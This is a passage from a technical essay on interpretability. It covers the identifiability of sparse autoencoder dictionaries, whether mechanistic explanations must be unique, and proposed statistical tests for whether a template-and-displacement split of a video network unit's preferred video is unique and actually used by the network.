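When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs still explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active items allows fewer alternative solutions.

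They also trained autoencoders on activations from real language models and compared them with partly random versions. Some versions froze the dictionary at its random starting values, others froze the weights that determine when each dictionary item becomes active, and the mildest only kept each item close to its random starting direction. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has found real features, the partly random versions should do much worse.

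The random versions often scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders. To measure how interpretable the items are, one language model described each item, and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the random versions and 90% for the ordinary ones. On identifying concepts such as sentiment from a single item, the random versions scored 0.69 and the ordinary ones 0.72. On changing one fact in the model without affecting others, the random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

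These comparisons are less damning than they seem, because the closest matches generally came from the mildest restriction, which lets an item differ from its starting direction by up to 37 degrees. Up to 36% of the item's squared length can therefore come from training. With a completely fixed dictionary, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one design, and scores for changing facts were also clearly lower. But a fixed random dictionary could still match a trained one at identifying concepts, and both scored 0.70 in one comparison. With tens of thousands of items, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, and leave open whether autoencoders can find real features.

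### One dictionary, several codes

Training an autoencoder twice from different random starting values often gives different results. Researchers usually measure this by comparing the two dictionaries, but Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary need not give stable codes. A small example shows why. Suppose a dictionary contains the items (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activations are (1.4, 1.4). There are at least two exact codes:

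1.4 · (1, 0) + 1.4 · (0, 1) = (1.4, 1.4)

1 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 1.4)

Both codes use two items, but they have none in common. Two autoencoders with this same dictionary could therefore represent the same input with completely different concepts.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes, apart from the order and sign of the items, under four conditions:

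- Both reconstruct the activations with little error.
- The dictionary approximately preserves length. If we take the items that are active in any two observed codes and give them new weights, the squared length of their weighted sum must be close to the sum of the squared weights.
- The items occur in sufficiently varied combinations, so that no two items always appear together.
- Within each combination, the weights vary over a whole range of values, and not just along a few fixed proportions.

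The example violates the second condition. Subtracting the second code from the first gives the weights 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1. Their squares add up to 5.92, but the weighted sum of the items is zero.

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design in three steps to get closer to these conditions. They allowed negative weights, then added a regulariser that favours length-preserving dictionaries, and finally used an encoder that improves its code in five rounds. The table compares results from repeated training on artificial data and on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Dictionary similarity is 1 if the matched items point in the same directions. Code overlap is the number of items active in both codes, divided by the number active in at least one.

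| Design | Artificial data: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap | Pythia: error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative weights | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| And the regulariser | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| And the five-round encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

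On the artificial data, the full set of changes made the results almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, it gave the lowest error but also the least stable dictionary and codes. Each code has 40 active items, so an overlap of 0.375 means two runs agree on roughly 22 of them. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different runs get stuck in different solutions. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero. An error of 0.148 is large for activations that they scaled to length 1.

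### Evidence for a unique dictionary

Instability during training doesn't prove that a network has no natural parts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that it does, with every input represented as an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary of M. The paper also assumes that the dictionary preserves length well enough to make each code unique, and that the features are "rich", meaning every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied weights.

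Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary can describe every input with fewer than K features. Any exact dictionary with fewer than M items must use at least 2K of them for some inputs. The original dictionary is therefore the only efficient one, apart from the order of its items. This uniqueness follows from sparsity and varied combinations, rather than from the independence of the factors as in independent component analysis.

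Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents a single word for the pair. This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, the one for the pair and another meaning "without the sidewalk". Having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" uses fewer words overall if both occur alone often enough.

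In practice, M is unknown and probably very large, so Peng and colleagues also prove a result about dictionaries that are too small. If such a dictionary fits almost as well as possible, with the right number of active items, it still recovers the most common features. More precisely, it recovers each feature whose frequency is large enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. This leads to three predictions:

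1. Many items in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
2. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower subtypes.

The third prediction is surprising because of *feature splitting*, in which several narrower items in a larger dictionary replace a broad item from a small one. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of pets. If a dictionary has room for one item, that item represents pets in general. With room for two, the most efficient items are "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general item disappears. With room for three, the dictionary can have separate items for pets, dogs and cats, and the general item returns.

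They tested the predictions on two networks that turn texts into lists of numbers, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items. About 70% of the items in the 4,096-item dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their items. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15%.

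The third prediction also held up. The two largest dictionaries were best at recovering both broad and narrow categories for groups of concepts such as places and species. In one network, an item for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and accurate again in larger ones. This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active items in the smaller dictionaries. Some feature splitting may therefore come from limiting the number of active items too strictly.

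These results are good evidence that dictionaries can find stable features, but the theorem explains only part of the 70%. If the nth most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/n², the number of features the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. For 4,096 items the square root is 64, and the guarantee also includes an unknown constant. The test counts two items as a match if their directions differ by up to 46 degrees, although random directions in thousands of dimensions would be nearly at right angles.

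The stability could also come from the texts. Texts about jazz have much in common whatever network processes them, so a dictionary might contain a stable item for jazz even if the network doesn't compute with that item. Using different collections of text makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since jazz can occur in both. The predictions are about which items reappear, and testing them didn't involve changing an item to see what the network does.

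The theory fits some of the evidence against autoencoders. The designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested found mainly the most frequent features, as we would expect if small or imperfect dictionaries recover those first. However, the theorem itself doesn't apply to those designs, because they left too much variation unexplained. Like the results of Nelson and colleagues, the theorem gives conditions that would make a dictionary unique, but real autoencoders may not meet them.

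### Must an explanation be unique?

Realists think an explanation should describe the mechanism the network actually has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which requires an explanation to refer to real entities in the network, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, and make testable predictions. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the same definition. Nelson and colleagues argue that if the aim is to find the true mechanism and two autoencoders suggest different ones, they "surely cannot both be correct".

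Different explanations can both be true if each leaves something out. The neuron with three activation levels distinguishes "both inputs are 1" from everything else, and it does the same for "both inputs are 0". A realist can reply that there is one fuller description, in which the activation falls as more inputs are 1, and that both logic gates follow from it. This is a good reply, and it suggests that some of the XOR network's many interpretations arise because the analyst describes it only with logic gates. The fuller description of Yavuz's language models would have to list all the groups of neurons that can change an answer. It might be unique, but it would be much longer than the explanations people hope to find.

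Pragmatists think an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what the network does. In a debate that Méloux and colleagues mention, critics of one method argued that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation may misrepresent the mechanism. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let them predict and control the network.

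An explanation can work for one intervention and fail for another. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked a language model about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The selected neurons evidently help the model answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city.

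A pragmatist could say that both findings are useful for different purposes, and that researchers should state their purpose in advance. This works well for a narrow purpose, such as lowering the model's confidence. But if the purpose is to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations, it matters which of several explanations is right, because explanations that fit every past test may lead to different predictions for the next one.

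Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations didn't narrow them down to one in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. The case for simplicity is stronger in Peng and colleagues' theorem, since only one dictionary is efficient under its assumptions, but one of those assumptions is that the network has sparse parts. Without it, the simplest description may not match what the network does. Similarly, for the curves that Chakraborty and Panaretos studied, a smoothness penalty would favour an explanation without warping even if warping had produced the curves.

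Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that feature splitting is a problem only if one assumes a single level of detail is correct. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

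*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) provides some support for this view. It compares circuits made of whole components, such as blocks of neurons, with circuits made of individual neurons. The components in a circuit stay much the same across examples of a task, but different tasks use many of the same ones. Circuits of neurons are more specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. An analyst would therefore choose whole components to find what all examples of a task have in common, and neurons to distinguish tasks.

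Differences in level don't explain all the disagreements, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying the network. Biologists can study both organs and cells without contradiction, but if two accounts of the same cell conflict, they still have to resolve the conflict. Evidence may never settle some disagreements. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

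Uniqueness matters most when a claim is true in one explanation and false in another that fits equally well. An analyst can avoid this problem by claiming only what the explanations have in common. For the copying circuits, that is the connections that most searches find. For the language models in which separate groups of neurons can each change the answer, no neuron belongs to every group, so it is safer to claim what the neurons do together than to claim that any one of them is necessary.

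Claims about how the pattern in a preferred video moves between frames are safer than claims about the template, because changing the template doesn't change this movement. But a drifting grating can also be described as a sum of flickering patterns, so even the claim that something moves depends on which kinds of description the analyst allows.

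## Which tests show that a split is not unique?

Finding one equally good alternative proves that a split isn't unique, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the split is unique. The tests in this section use only the preferred video and the fitting program, not the network, so they can't show whether the network uses the parts. Researchers in other fields already apply similar tests to their own models, but applying them to preferred videos is a proposal that no one has carried out in full.

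The tests should come before any interpretation of the parts. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026), a guide for people who fit differential equations, lists estimating parameters before checking their uniqueness as a common mistake. Another is to treat non-uniqueness as a software problem. Non-uniqueness comes from the model and the choice of measurements, so a better optimiser can't remove it.

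### Refitting with other settings

Li and Li's experiment with different penalty terms was a partial version of this test, but they didn't report whether the four results rebuilt the video equally well. A full version would have four steps:

1. Record the reconstruction error of the original split and set a limit, for example 5% above it.
2. Repeat the fit with each of the three penalties at a tenth of its usual weight, at its usual weight and at ten times that weight. Use the first, eighth and last frames as the reference, and ten random starting points. All combinations together make 27 × 3 × 10 = 810 fits.
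3. Discard every fit whose error exceeds the limit, because it may simply be unfinished.
4. Compare the remaining fits. Report how many pixels apart their movements are, and how often they point in opposite directions.

The limit of 5% is arbitrary. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* bases a similar limit on the mismatch between data and model, but acknowledges that the threshold is a choice. A preferred video has no measurement noise to justify a particular number. Still, an analyst who accepts an error in one split can't reject another split for the same error. Repeating the comparison with limits of 1% and 10% would show how much the choice matters.

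If the remaining fits differ, the split isn't unique, and the kind of difference determines which conclusions are in doubt. Differences of a tenth of a pixel are probably harmless. If neighbouring patches move in opposite directions in one fit and together in another, the finding of interleaved motion is unreliable. Agreement between the fits is only modest evidence of uniqueness, because the same program produced all 810 and may have missed the same alternatives each time.

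*Profile likelihood* is a more systematic way to look for alternatives. It holds one quantity at a series of values, refits everything else each time, and records how good the best fit is (Eisenberg and Hayashi, 2013, *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling*). In the earlier example of two numbers whose product is 12, holding the first at 2, 3 and 4 gives 6, 4 and 3 for the second. The error is zero each time, so the profile is flat and the data don't determine the first number. Plotting the second number against the first gives the curve ab = 12, which shows that the data do determine the product.

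*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) also describes profiles that give a limit on only one side. For example, suppose a plain white background extends to the right of a black object. A background pixel must take its colour from the right of the object's edge, but it can take it from anywhere in the background. The video therefore gives a lower limit for the pixel's horizontal offset, but the only upper limit is set by the template's border.

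Profiling only the few quantities that a conclusion depends on, such as the speed of one patch, makes more sense than profiling all 573,440 unknowns of a colour split. Profiling them all would be slow, and the results would be hard to interpret because, as Eisenberg and Hayashi warn, the plotted curves can become arbitrary when several parameters compensate for one another.

One test is to plot the reconstruction error and the penalties separately. In a plain patch, the error is the same at every speed that keeps the pixels within the plain area, while the smoothness penalty is lowest if the patch moves with its surroundings. Their sum therefore has a clear minimum, which could be mistaken for evidence from the video but comes entirely from the penalty.

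### Measuring the influence of the prior

Economists have a way to measure how much such a preference contributes to a result. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, study models in which different parameter values predict exactly the same data. No amount of data can change how a prior distributes probability among such values. They therefore calculate one range for the result under a single prior and a wider one that holds for every prior of this kind. The influence of the chosen prior is

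1 − (width of the range with one prior) / (width of the range for all priors)

In one of their models, the standard method gives a 90% range of −0.40 to −0.01 for the response of economic output two and a half years after a change in monetary policy, so output appears to fall. The range for all priors is −0.50 to 0.13, which also allows no change or a rise. The choice of prior reduced the width of the range from 0.63 to 0.39, or by 38%, which was enough to make the fall look clear. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) mentions other applications in which much of the apparent information came from the prior.

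An analyst could adapt this measure to a split by comparing the fits that use the original settings with all the fits that meet the error limit. Suppose a patch moves at 0.9 to 1.1 pixels per frame in the fits that use the original settings, and at 0.5 to 2.5 across all the fits. The settings have narrowed the range by 1 − 0.2/2, or 90%. Random refitting will often miss the extremes, so searching directly for the lowest and highest speeds that keep the error within the limit would be better. Giacomini and Kitagawa also use optimisation to find the ends of their ranges.

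### Transforming the template

Another test is to rearrange the template, adjust the displacement fields so that the video stays the same, and check whether the conclusion changes. This requires no new fit, since both new parts follow directly from the rearrangement.

Suppose a pattern drifts one pixel to the left per frame, so that column x of frame t takes its colour from template position x + t. Stretching the template to twice its width moves this position to 2(x + t). The table shows what happens to column 10 between frames 3 and 4:

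| | Original template | Stretched template |
|---|---|---|
| Template position in frame 3 | 13 | 26 |
| Offset in frame 3 | 3 | 16 |
| Template position in frame 4 | 14 | 28 |
| Offset in frame 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Difference between the offsets | 1 | 2 |
| Column of frame 4 that matches column 10 of frame 3 | 9 | 9 |

The difference between the displacement fields doubles, although the video is the same. The last row gives the composed map ψ_s⁻¹ ∘ ψ_t for t = 3 and s = 4, which is a movement of one pixel to the left for both templates.

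The analyst should report whether each conclusion still holds when the template is stretched, mirrored or rotated. A speed read from the composed map passes this test, but a speed read from the difference between displacement fields fails. A claim that two patches move in opposite directions still holds when the whole template is mirrored, because both directions reverse. But the analyst could also mirror only the part of the template that one patch uses, which reverses only that patch's direction. The analyst should therefore read even relative directions from the composed map.

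Li and Li's fit would not produce the stretched template, because they require the template to resemble the first frame. This requirement is a convention, and the video provides no evidence against the stretched template. The convention is harmless if the analyst states it and the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Biologists use similar conventions in models that predict the activity of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a term from physics, *gauge freedoms*, for parameter changes that don't affect the predictions. In a small example from *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026), a sequence is a single letter, A or B, and the activity is 0 for A and 2 for B. The model predicts the activity as a constant plus the letter's effect. The constant, A's effect and B's effect could be 0, 0 and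 2, or 1, −1 and 1, or more generally z, −z and 2 − z for any number z.

Requiring the two effects to add up to zero selects 1, −1 and 1. B's effect on its own depends on this convention, but B's effect minus A's is always 2. In the warp model, the composed map likewise stays the same whichever convention is chosen.

Posfai and colleagues point out that a penalty on the parameters, unlike a convention, changes the model's predictions. Li and Li's penalties likewise alter the rebuilt video as well as selecting among equivalent splits. To separate these effects, an analyst could first fix the acceptable error, then look for the smoothest split that meets it.

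### Finding changes that cancel out

The transformation test covers only the changes that the analyst thinks of. Calculus can reveal others, at least small ones. If the template changes by δI and the displacement fields by δD_t, the video changes by approximately

δV_t(p) = δI(ψ_t(p)) + ∇I(ψ_t(p)) · δD_t(p)

where ∇I is the rate at which the template's colour changes in each direction. A combination of changes for which the two terms cancel at every pixel is a *null direction*. It alters the parts but, to first order, not the video.

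Eisenberg and Hayashi look for null directions with a *sensitivity matrix*, which has one row for each measured value and one column for each unknown. Each entry is the rate at which that measured value changes with that unknown. The matrix's rank, its number of linearly independent rows, is the number of independent combinations of unknowns that the data determine near the fitted values. The number of independent null directions is the number of unknowns minus the rank.

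For 16 frames of 128 × 128 pixels, the counts are as follows:

| | Grey video | Colour video |
|---|---|---|
| Template values | 16,384 | 49,152 |
| Offsets | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| All unknowns | 540,672 | 573,440 |
| Equations (pixel values in the video) | 262,144 | 786,432 |

A grey video has at least 540,672 − 262,144 = 278,528 null directions, whatever it shows. A colour video has more equations than unknowns, but this doesn't prove that its split is unique, because some equations may repeat others. For example, x + y = 1, 2x + 2y = 2 and 3x + 3y = 3 are three equations in two unknowns, but they allow any value of x.

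Some of the repetition in a colour video comes from the colours, because the three channels give only one independent equation at a border between two plain colours. In the extreme case, a grey video and template stored in three identical channels still leave one null direction per pixel per frame, 262,144 in total.

Changes of template leave null directions even if the three channels vary in different ways. Let w be a small movement of each template position. If δD_t(p) = w(ψ_t(p)) and δI = −∇I · w, the two terms in the equation cancel. Since w has two components at each of 16,384 positions, there are up to 32,768 of these directions. On a real pixel grid, blending between pixels makes the cancellation approximate, so the analyst should look for very small singular values of the matrix as well as zeros.

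The calculation is practical because almost all of the matrix's entries are zero. The matrix for a colour video has about 451 billion entries, but each pixel value depends on only two offsets and, with the usual blending, at most four template values, so at most 4.7 million entries are nonzero. Software for sparse matrices can search for the smallest singular values without storing the zeros.

The results should include the number of null or nearly null directions and how far the parts can move along them before the error exceeds the limit. The distance matters because first-order results can be misleading. For example, ∇I is zero at the centre of a smooth bright spot, so a tiny offset seems to have no effect, but a larger one makes the pixel darker. Repeating the calculation with the penalties included would also show which directions only the prior rules out.

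If the parts can move a long way along a null direction, the split isn't unique. Even if there are no null directions, other splits may exist further away. For example, shifting a grating by a whole wavelength in one frame doesn't change the video, although smaller shifts do. Eisenberg and Hayashi distinguish local from global uniqueness, and note that most numerical methods test only local uniqueness.

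### Fitting flicker instead of movement

Refitting the warp model will never show that a different kind of model fits equally well. Chakraborty and Panaretos give an example with curves that start at zero. Halfway through, about half of the curves have reached 56% of their final height and the others 44%. The curves could all be straight lines with their timing distorted in one of two ways, or they could have two different shapes and no timing distortion. Both explanations fit exactly. To rule out this ambiguity, the analyst has to restrict the undistorted shapes enough that distorting the timing of one never produces another.

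The separable model is the obvious alternative to the warp model. For a colour video of this size, each separable component has 49,152 values for its pattern and 16 for its time course. Eleven components have 540,848 values, slightly fewer than the warp model's 573,440. But 16 components can rebuild any 16-frame video exactly and 11 may come close, so both models could fit well with about this many values, whatever the video shows.

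Smaller versions would allow a more informative comparison. The analyst could set the offsets only at the points of a coarse grid and interpolate between them:

| Warp model | Values | Separable model | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid of offsets per frame | 51,200 | One component | 49,168 |
| 39 × 39 grid of offsets per frame | 97,824 | Two components | 98,336 |

It would also help to hide a tenth of the pixels during the fit and compare the models' errors on the hidden pixels, since a flexible model can reproduce the pixels it was fitted to without capturing any real structure.

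The analyst should report the errors of both models at each size. If the warp model's error is much lower, movement describes the video better for the same number of values. If the errors are similar, the comparison doesn't support movement over flicker, and the displacement fields are weak evidence that the kernel prefers motion. If the separable model does better, the apparent jitter may well be flicker. Models with the same number of values can still differ in flexibility, so a small difference in error is weak evidence for either description.

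### Recovering known parts

Simulations with known answers are standard practice in statistics. Eisenberg and Hayashi simulate data without noise, so that any remaining ambiguity must come from the model and the choice of measurements. An analyst could similarly make videos from known parts and check whether the usual fit recovers them. The texture should resemble the ones in preferred videos, because movement is much easier to recover in some textures than in others. Three videos made from a previously fitted template would be a good start:

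- the whole template drifts steadily
- neighbouring patches jitter in opposite directions
- nothing moves, but the contrast of each patch rises and falls

For each video, the analyst should report the reconstruction error and the average error in the frame-to-frame movements, in pixels. The flickering video has no movement, so it provides a baseline. If the fit gives half a pixel of jitter for that video, the same amount in a preferred video is not evidence of movement.

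If the fit gives the wrong parts, the analyst can find out why by comparing their total loss with that of the true parts. If the true parts have a lower loss, the optimiser got stuck, and more starting points may help. If the wrong parts have a lower loss but rebuild the video no better, the penalties favour the wrong answer, and a better optimiser would only find wrong answers more reliably.

If the program recovers known movements from a similar texture, that shows only that the program works. But if it can't recover them, there is little reason to trust the movements it finds in the preferred video.

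### What to report if a split is not unique

An analyst can still report quantities that all equivalent splits share. *Parameter identifiability, parameter estimation and model prediction for differential equation models* (2024) demonstrates this with simulated data from a model with three parameters, J = 1, D = 1 and k = 0.1. The model's predictions depend only on J/√(kD) and √(k/D), which don't change if all three parameters double. The data therefore can't determine the parameters separately, but they do give finite 95% ranges for the two combinations. The range for J/√(kD) is 2.243 to 5.121, which includes the true value of 3.16, and the range for √(k/D) is 0.279 to 0.349, which includes the true value of 0.316.

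In the warp model, the quantities that can still be determined depend on the ambiguity. In the table, "movement across edges" means the component of a small movement along the direction in which colour changes.

| Quantity | Change of template | Sliding along lines of equal colour | Shift by a whole repeat of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the template | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
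| Difference between displacement fields | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Composed map between frames | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Movement across edges | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |
| Movement across edges, give or take whole repeats | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

If a quantity is the same in every split that reproduces a video exactly, the video alone determines it. One could therefore calculate it without a split, for example by using the brightness constraint for small movements across edges, though a split may make it easier to see. But all the movements in the table assume the warp model, so if a separable model fits equally well, the analyst should qualify claims about them with "if we describe the video as a moving texture".

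Equivalent splits give different answers to some questions, such as what proportion of a video moves left. The analyst can then report every answer these splits give. Economists call this approach *partial identification*. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) reviews methods for calculating such sets of answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) illustrates the approach with missing data. If nothing is known about the missing values, the analyst calculates the result for their most extreme possible values.

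Plain areas of a video are like missing data, because the video doesn't show whether they move. Suppose 40% of the pixels clearly move left, 20% clearly don't, and the remaining 40% are in plain areas. The proportion that moves left is between 40% and 80%. If we assume that the plain areas behave like the rest, we get a single answer, 67%. Manski considers the equivalent assumption about missing data rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. A smoothness penalty would also produce a single answer, because it fills in the plain areas from their surroundings.

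A wide range of this kind shows how much a precise answer would depend on assumptions. Some researchers object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach for surveys in 1954 but later played it down for this reason. Manski sees no good reason to believe that the simplest hypothesis is the most likely to be true, so he would not use simplicity to choose one answer from the range.

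Adding assumptions one at a time shows which of them narrow the range of possible estimates. Giacomini and Kitagawa did this for the response of economic output after three months. With hardly any restrictions, the average estimate could be anywhere from −0.84 to 0.85, depending on the prior. Assumptions about the direction of certain effects narrowed this range to between −0.66 and 0.80, only 14% narrower. When they also assumed that output doesn't respond immediately, the range shrank to between −0.11 and 0.07, 89% narrower than at the start.

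An analyst could report a split in three steps, first using the warp model alone, then adding a limit on how much neighbouring offsets can differ, and finally tying the template to the first frame. If a patch's direction of motion becomes clear only at the last step, readers will know that it depends on the choice of frame.

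## Which tests show that the network uses the parts?

To test whether a network uses a texture and its movements separately, an analyst has to change the input or the network's internal activations and compare the result with what the split predicts. The preferred video alone isn't enough, because Geirhos and colleagues proved that it can't be used to predict a unit's response to other inputs without strong assumptions about the network.

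Researchers have published versions of most of the tests below for real neurons, whole layers or other interpretability methods. Applying them to the template and displacement fields of a preferred video is still a proposal.

### Feeding the rebuilt video back

The easiest test is to run the rebuilt video through the network and compare the activation it produces with the activation the original produces. Höfling and colleagues did something similar when they showed rebuilt videos to mouse retinas, whereas Li and Li compared videos only by eye.

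Small pixel errors can remove a unit's whole response. Suppose a unit adds up 80 pixel values with weights of +1 and −1, arranged like a chessboard. The video shows a faint matching chessboard, with pixel values of 0.52 where the weight is +1 and 0.48 where it is −1, so the activation is 40 × 0.52 − 40 × 0.48 = 1.6. If smoothing turns every pixel into 0.5, the activation falls to zero, although each pixel has changed by only 2% of the brightness range. A search would normally find a much stronger pattern for a first-layer kernel, but a deep unit may depend on faint details that earlier layers amplify.

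The comparison needs a baseline, such as the activation for a plain grey video. If the activation is 50 for the original, 10 for the grey video and 18 for the rebuilt video, the rebuilt video keeps (18 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 20% of the response. The analyst should also add random noise to the original until its pixel error equals that of the rebuilt video. If the noisy video keeps 90% of the response, the fit has lost something specific that the unit's response depends on. If it also keeps only 20%, the unit is sensitive to errors of this size in general, and the fit must be more accurate before the test can show much about the split.

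Passing this test only weakly supports a split. A template that is just a ramp from black to white can reproduce any grey video exactly, so it would keep 100% of the response, but that would not show that the unit prefers ramps.

### Changing the movement but not the texture

The next tests keep the frames or the template and change what happens over time:

| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
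|---|---|---|
| One frame, repeated | The appearance of that frame | All change over time disappears |
| Frames in a random order | Every frame | The order, and usually the size of each jump |
| Frames in reverse order | Every frame and the size of each jump | The direction of every movement |
| The template with other displacement fields | The template | The direction, speed or pattern of movement |

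Tang and colleagues used a repeated first frame as a control for their optimised brain videos. Repeating the frame that excites the unit most would be a stricter control. Even if that frame produces most of the video's response, the unit may still be tuned to motion, because a still frame can contain signs of movement, such as the streaks that Bladon and Bent found.

Shuffling a video's frames is an established control for testing whole layers. Zonneveld (2025) measured how sharply the features of video networks change direction from one frame to the next, and compared the result with that for 1,000 random orders of the same frames. In early layers, only SlowFast had significantly smoother features for the real order than for the shuffled orders. No network did in middle layers, but several convolutional networks did in late layers.

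Shuffling the frames of a preferred video doesn't remove movement. If a pattern drifts one pixel per frame for 16 frames, two frames chosen at random are 5.7 pixels apart on average, so the pattern moves nearly six times as fast in the shuffled video. A weaker response could mean that the unit responds less to high speeds. Reversing the frames keeps the speed the same, so it is a better test of whether the unit responds more to one direction. However, it would be a poor test of the jitter that Li and Li report, since a pattern that moves back and forth looks much the same in reverse.

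Applying other movements to the same template is more flexible. The analyst could rotate every offset by 90 degrees, double it, or replace the fitted movements with a steady drift. These versions should change the pixels by similar amounts from frame to frame. Otherwise, a template of vertical stripes would seem to show that the unit responds less to vertical movement, even though moving the stripes vertically leaves the video unchanged.

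One can also change the texture and keep the movement. *SemanticMoments* (2026) reports that the representations of current video networks shift noticeably when an edit changes a video's style but not its shapes or movements. This test has been published for whole videos and could be applied to single units.

### Pairing every texture with every movement

A full grid shows whether the effect of one part depends on the other. Ding and colleagues recombined fixed patterns and textures for real neurons, but they didn't test a full grid. Suppose an analyst shows a unit stripes and spots that each move left and right, and records these activations:

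| Unit A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 12 | 6 |
| Spots | 4 | 2 |

Each activation is the product of one number for the texture (3 for stripes, 1 for spots) and one for the movement (4 for left, 2 for right). Stripes produce three times the activation of spots in either direction, and leftward movement produces twice the activation of rightward movement for either texture. The analyst can therefore describe the two preferences separately, and could have predicted the activation for spots moving right from the other three (4 × 6/12 = 2).

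Another unit gives a different result:

| Unit B | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 10 | 4 |
| Spots | 4 | 10 |

The unit's average response is 7 for stripes, spots, leftward movement and rightward movement, so it has no separate preference for a pattern or a direction. It prefers two combinations equally, stripes moving left and spots moving right. If the search found only stripes moving left, a split would misleadingly present "stripes" and "left" as the unit's preferences.

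For larger grids, singular value decomposition finds the product that fits best, but its score can be misleading. Unit B's table has singular values of 14 and 6, so the best product accounts for 196/232, or 84%, of the squared activations. But this product is 7 in every cell, so it explains none of the variation around the average, which is what matters here. The analyst should also leave some combinations out of the fit and check whether the product predicts them.

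The grid is easiest to build for the two-stream networks that Feichtenhofer and colleagues studied, because these networks take the image and the optical flow as separate inputs and no one has to fit a template first.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two parts *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other. Appearance and motion interact in Unit A if we measure effects by subtraction, because leftward movement adds 6 to the activation for stripes but only 2 for spots. The interaction disappears if we take logarithms first, since log 12 − log 6 and log 4 − log 2 both equal log 2.

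No increasing function g can remove Unit B's interaction. Since g(10) is greater than g(4), leftward movement still gives the higher value for stripes and the lower one for spots. If the two parts simply added up, leftward movement would have the same effect on both textures. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* states the general rule that rescaling can't remove an interaction that reverses an order.

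The theory of *conjoint measurement*, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, is about when an increasing rescaling can turn the joint effect of two factors into a sum. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) mentions momentum as an example. Momentum is the product of mass and velocity, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

In a 2 × 2 table with four different activations, such a rescaling exists whenever there is no reversal. Larger tables have to meet further conditions. The activations in the following table rise from left to right in every row and from top to bottom in every column, so it has no reversals:

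| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Spots | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Rings | 5 | 7 | 9 |

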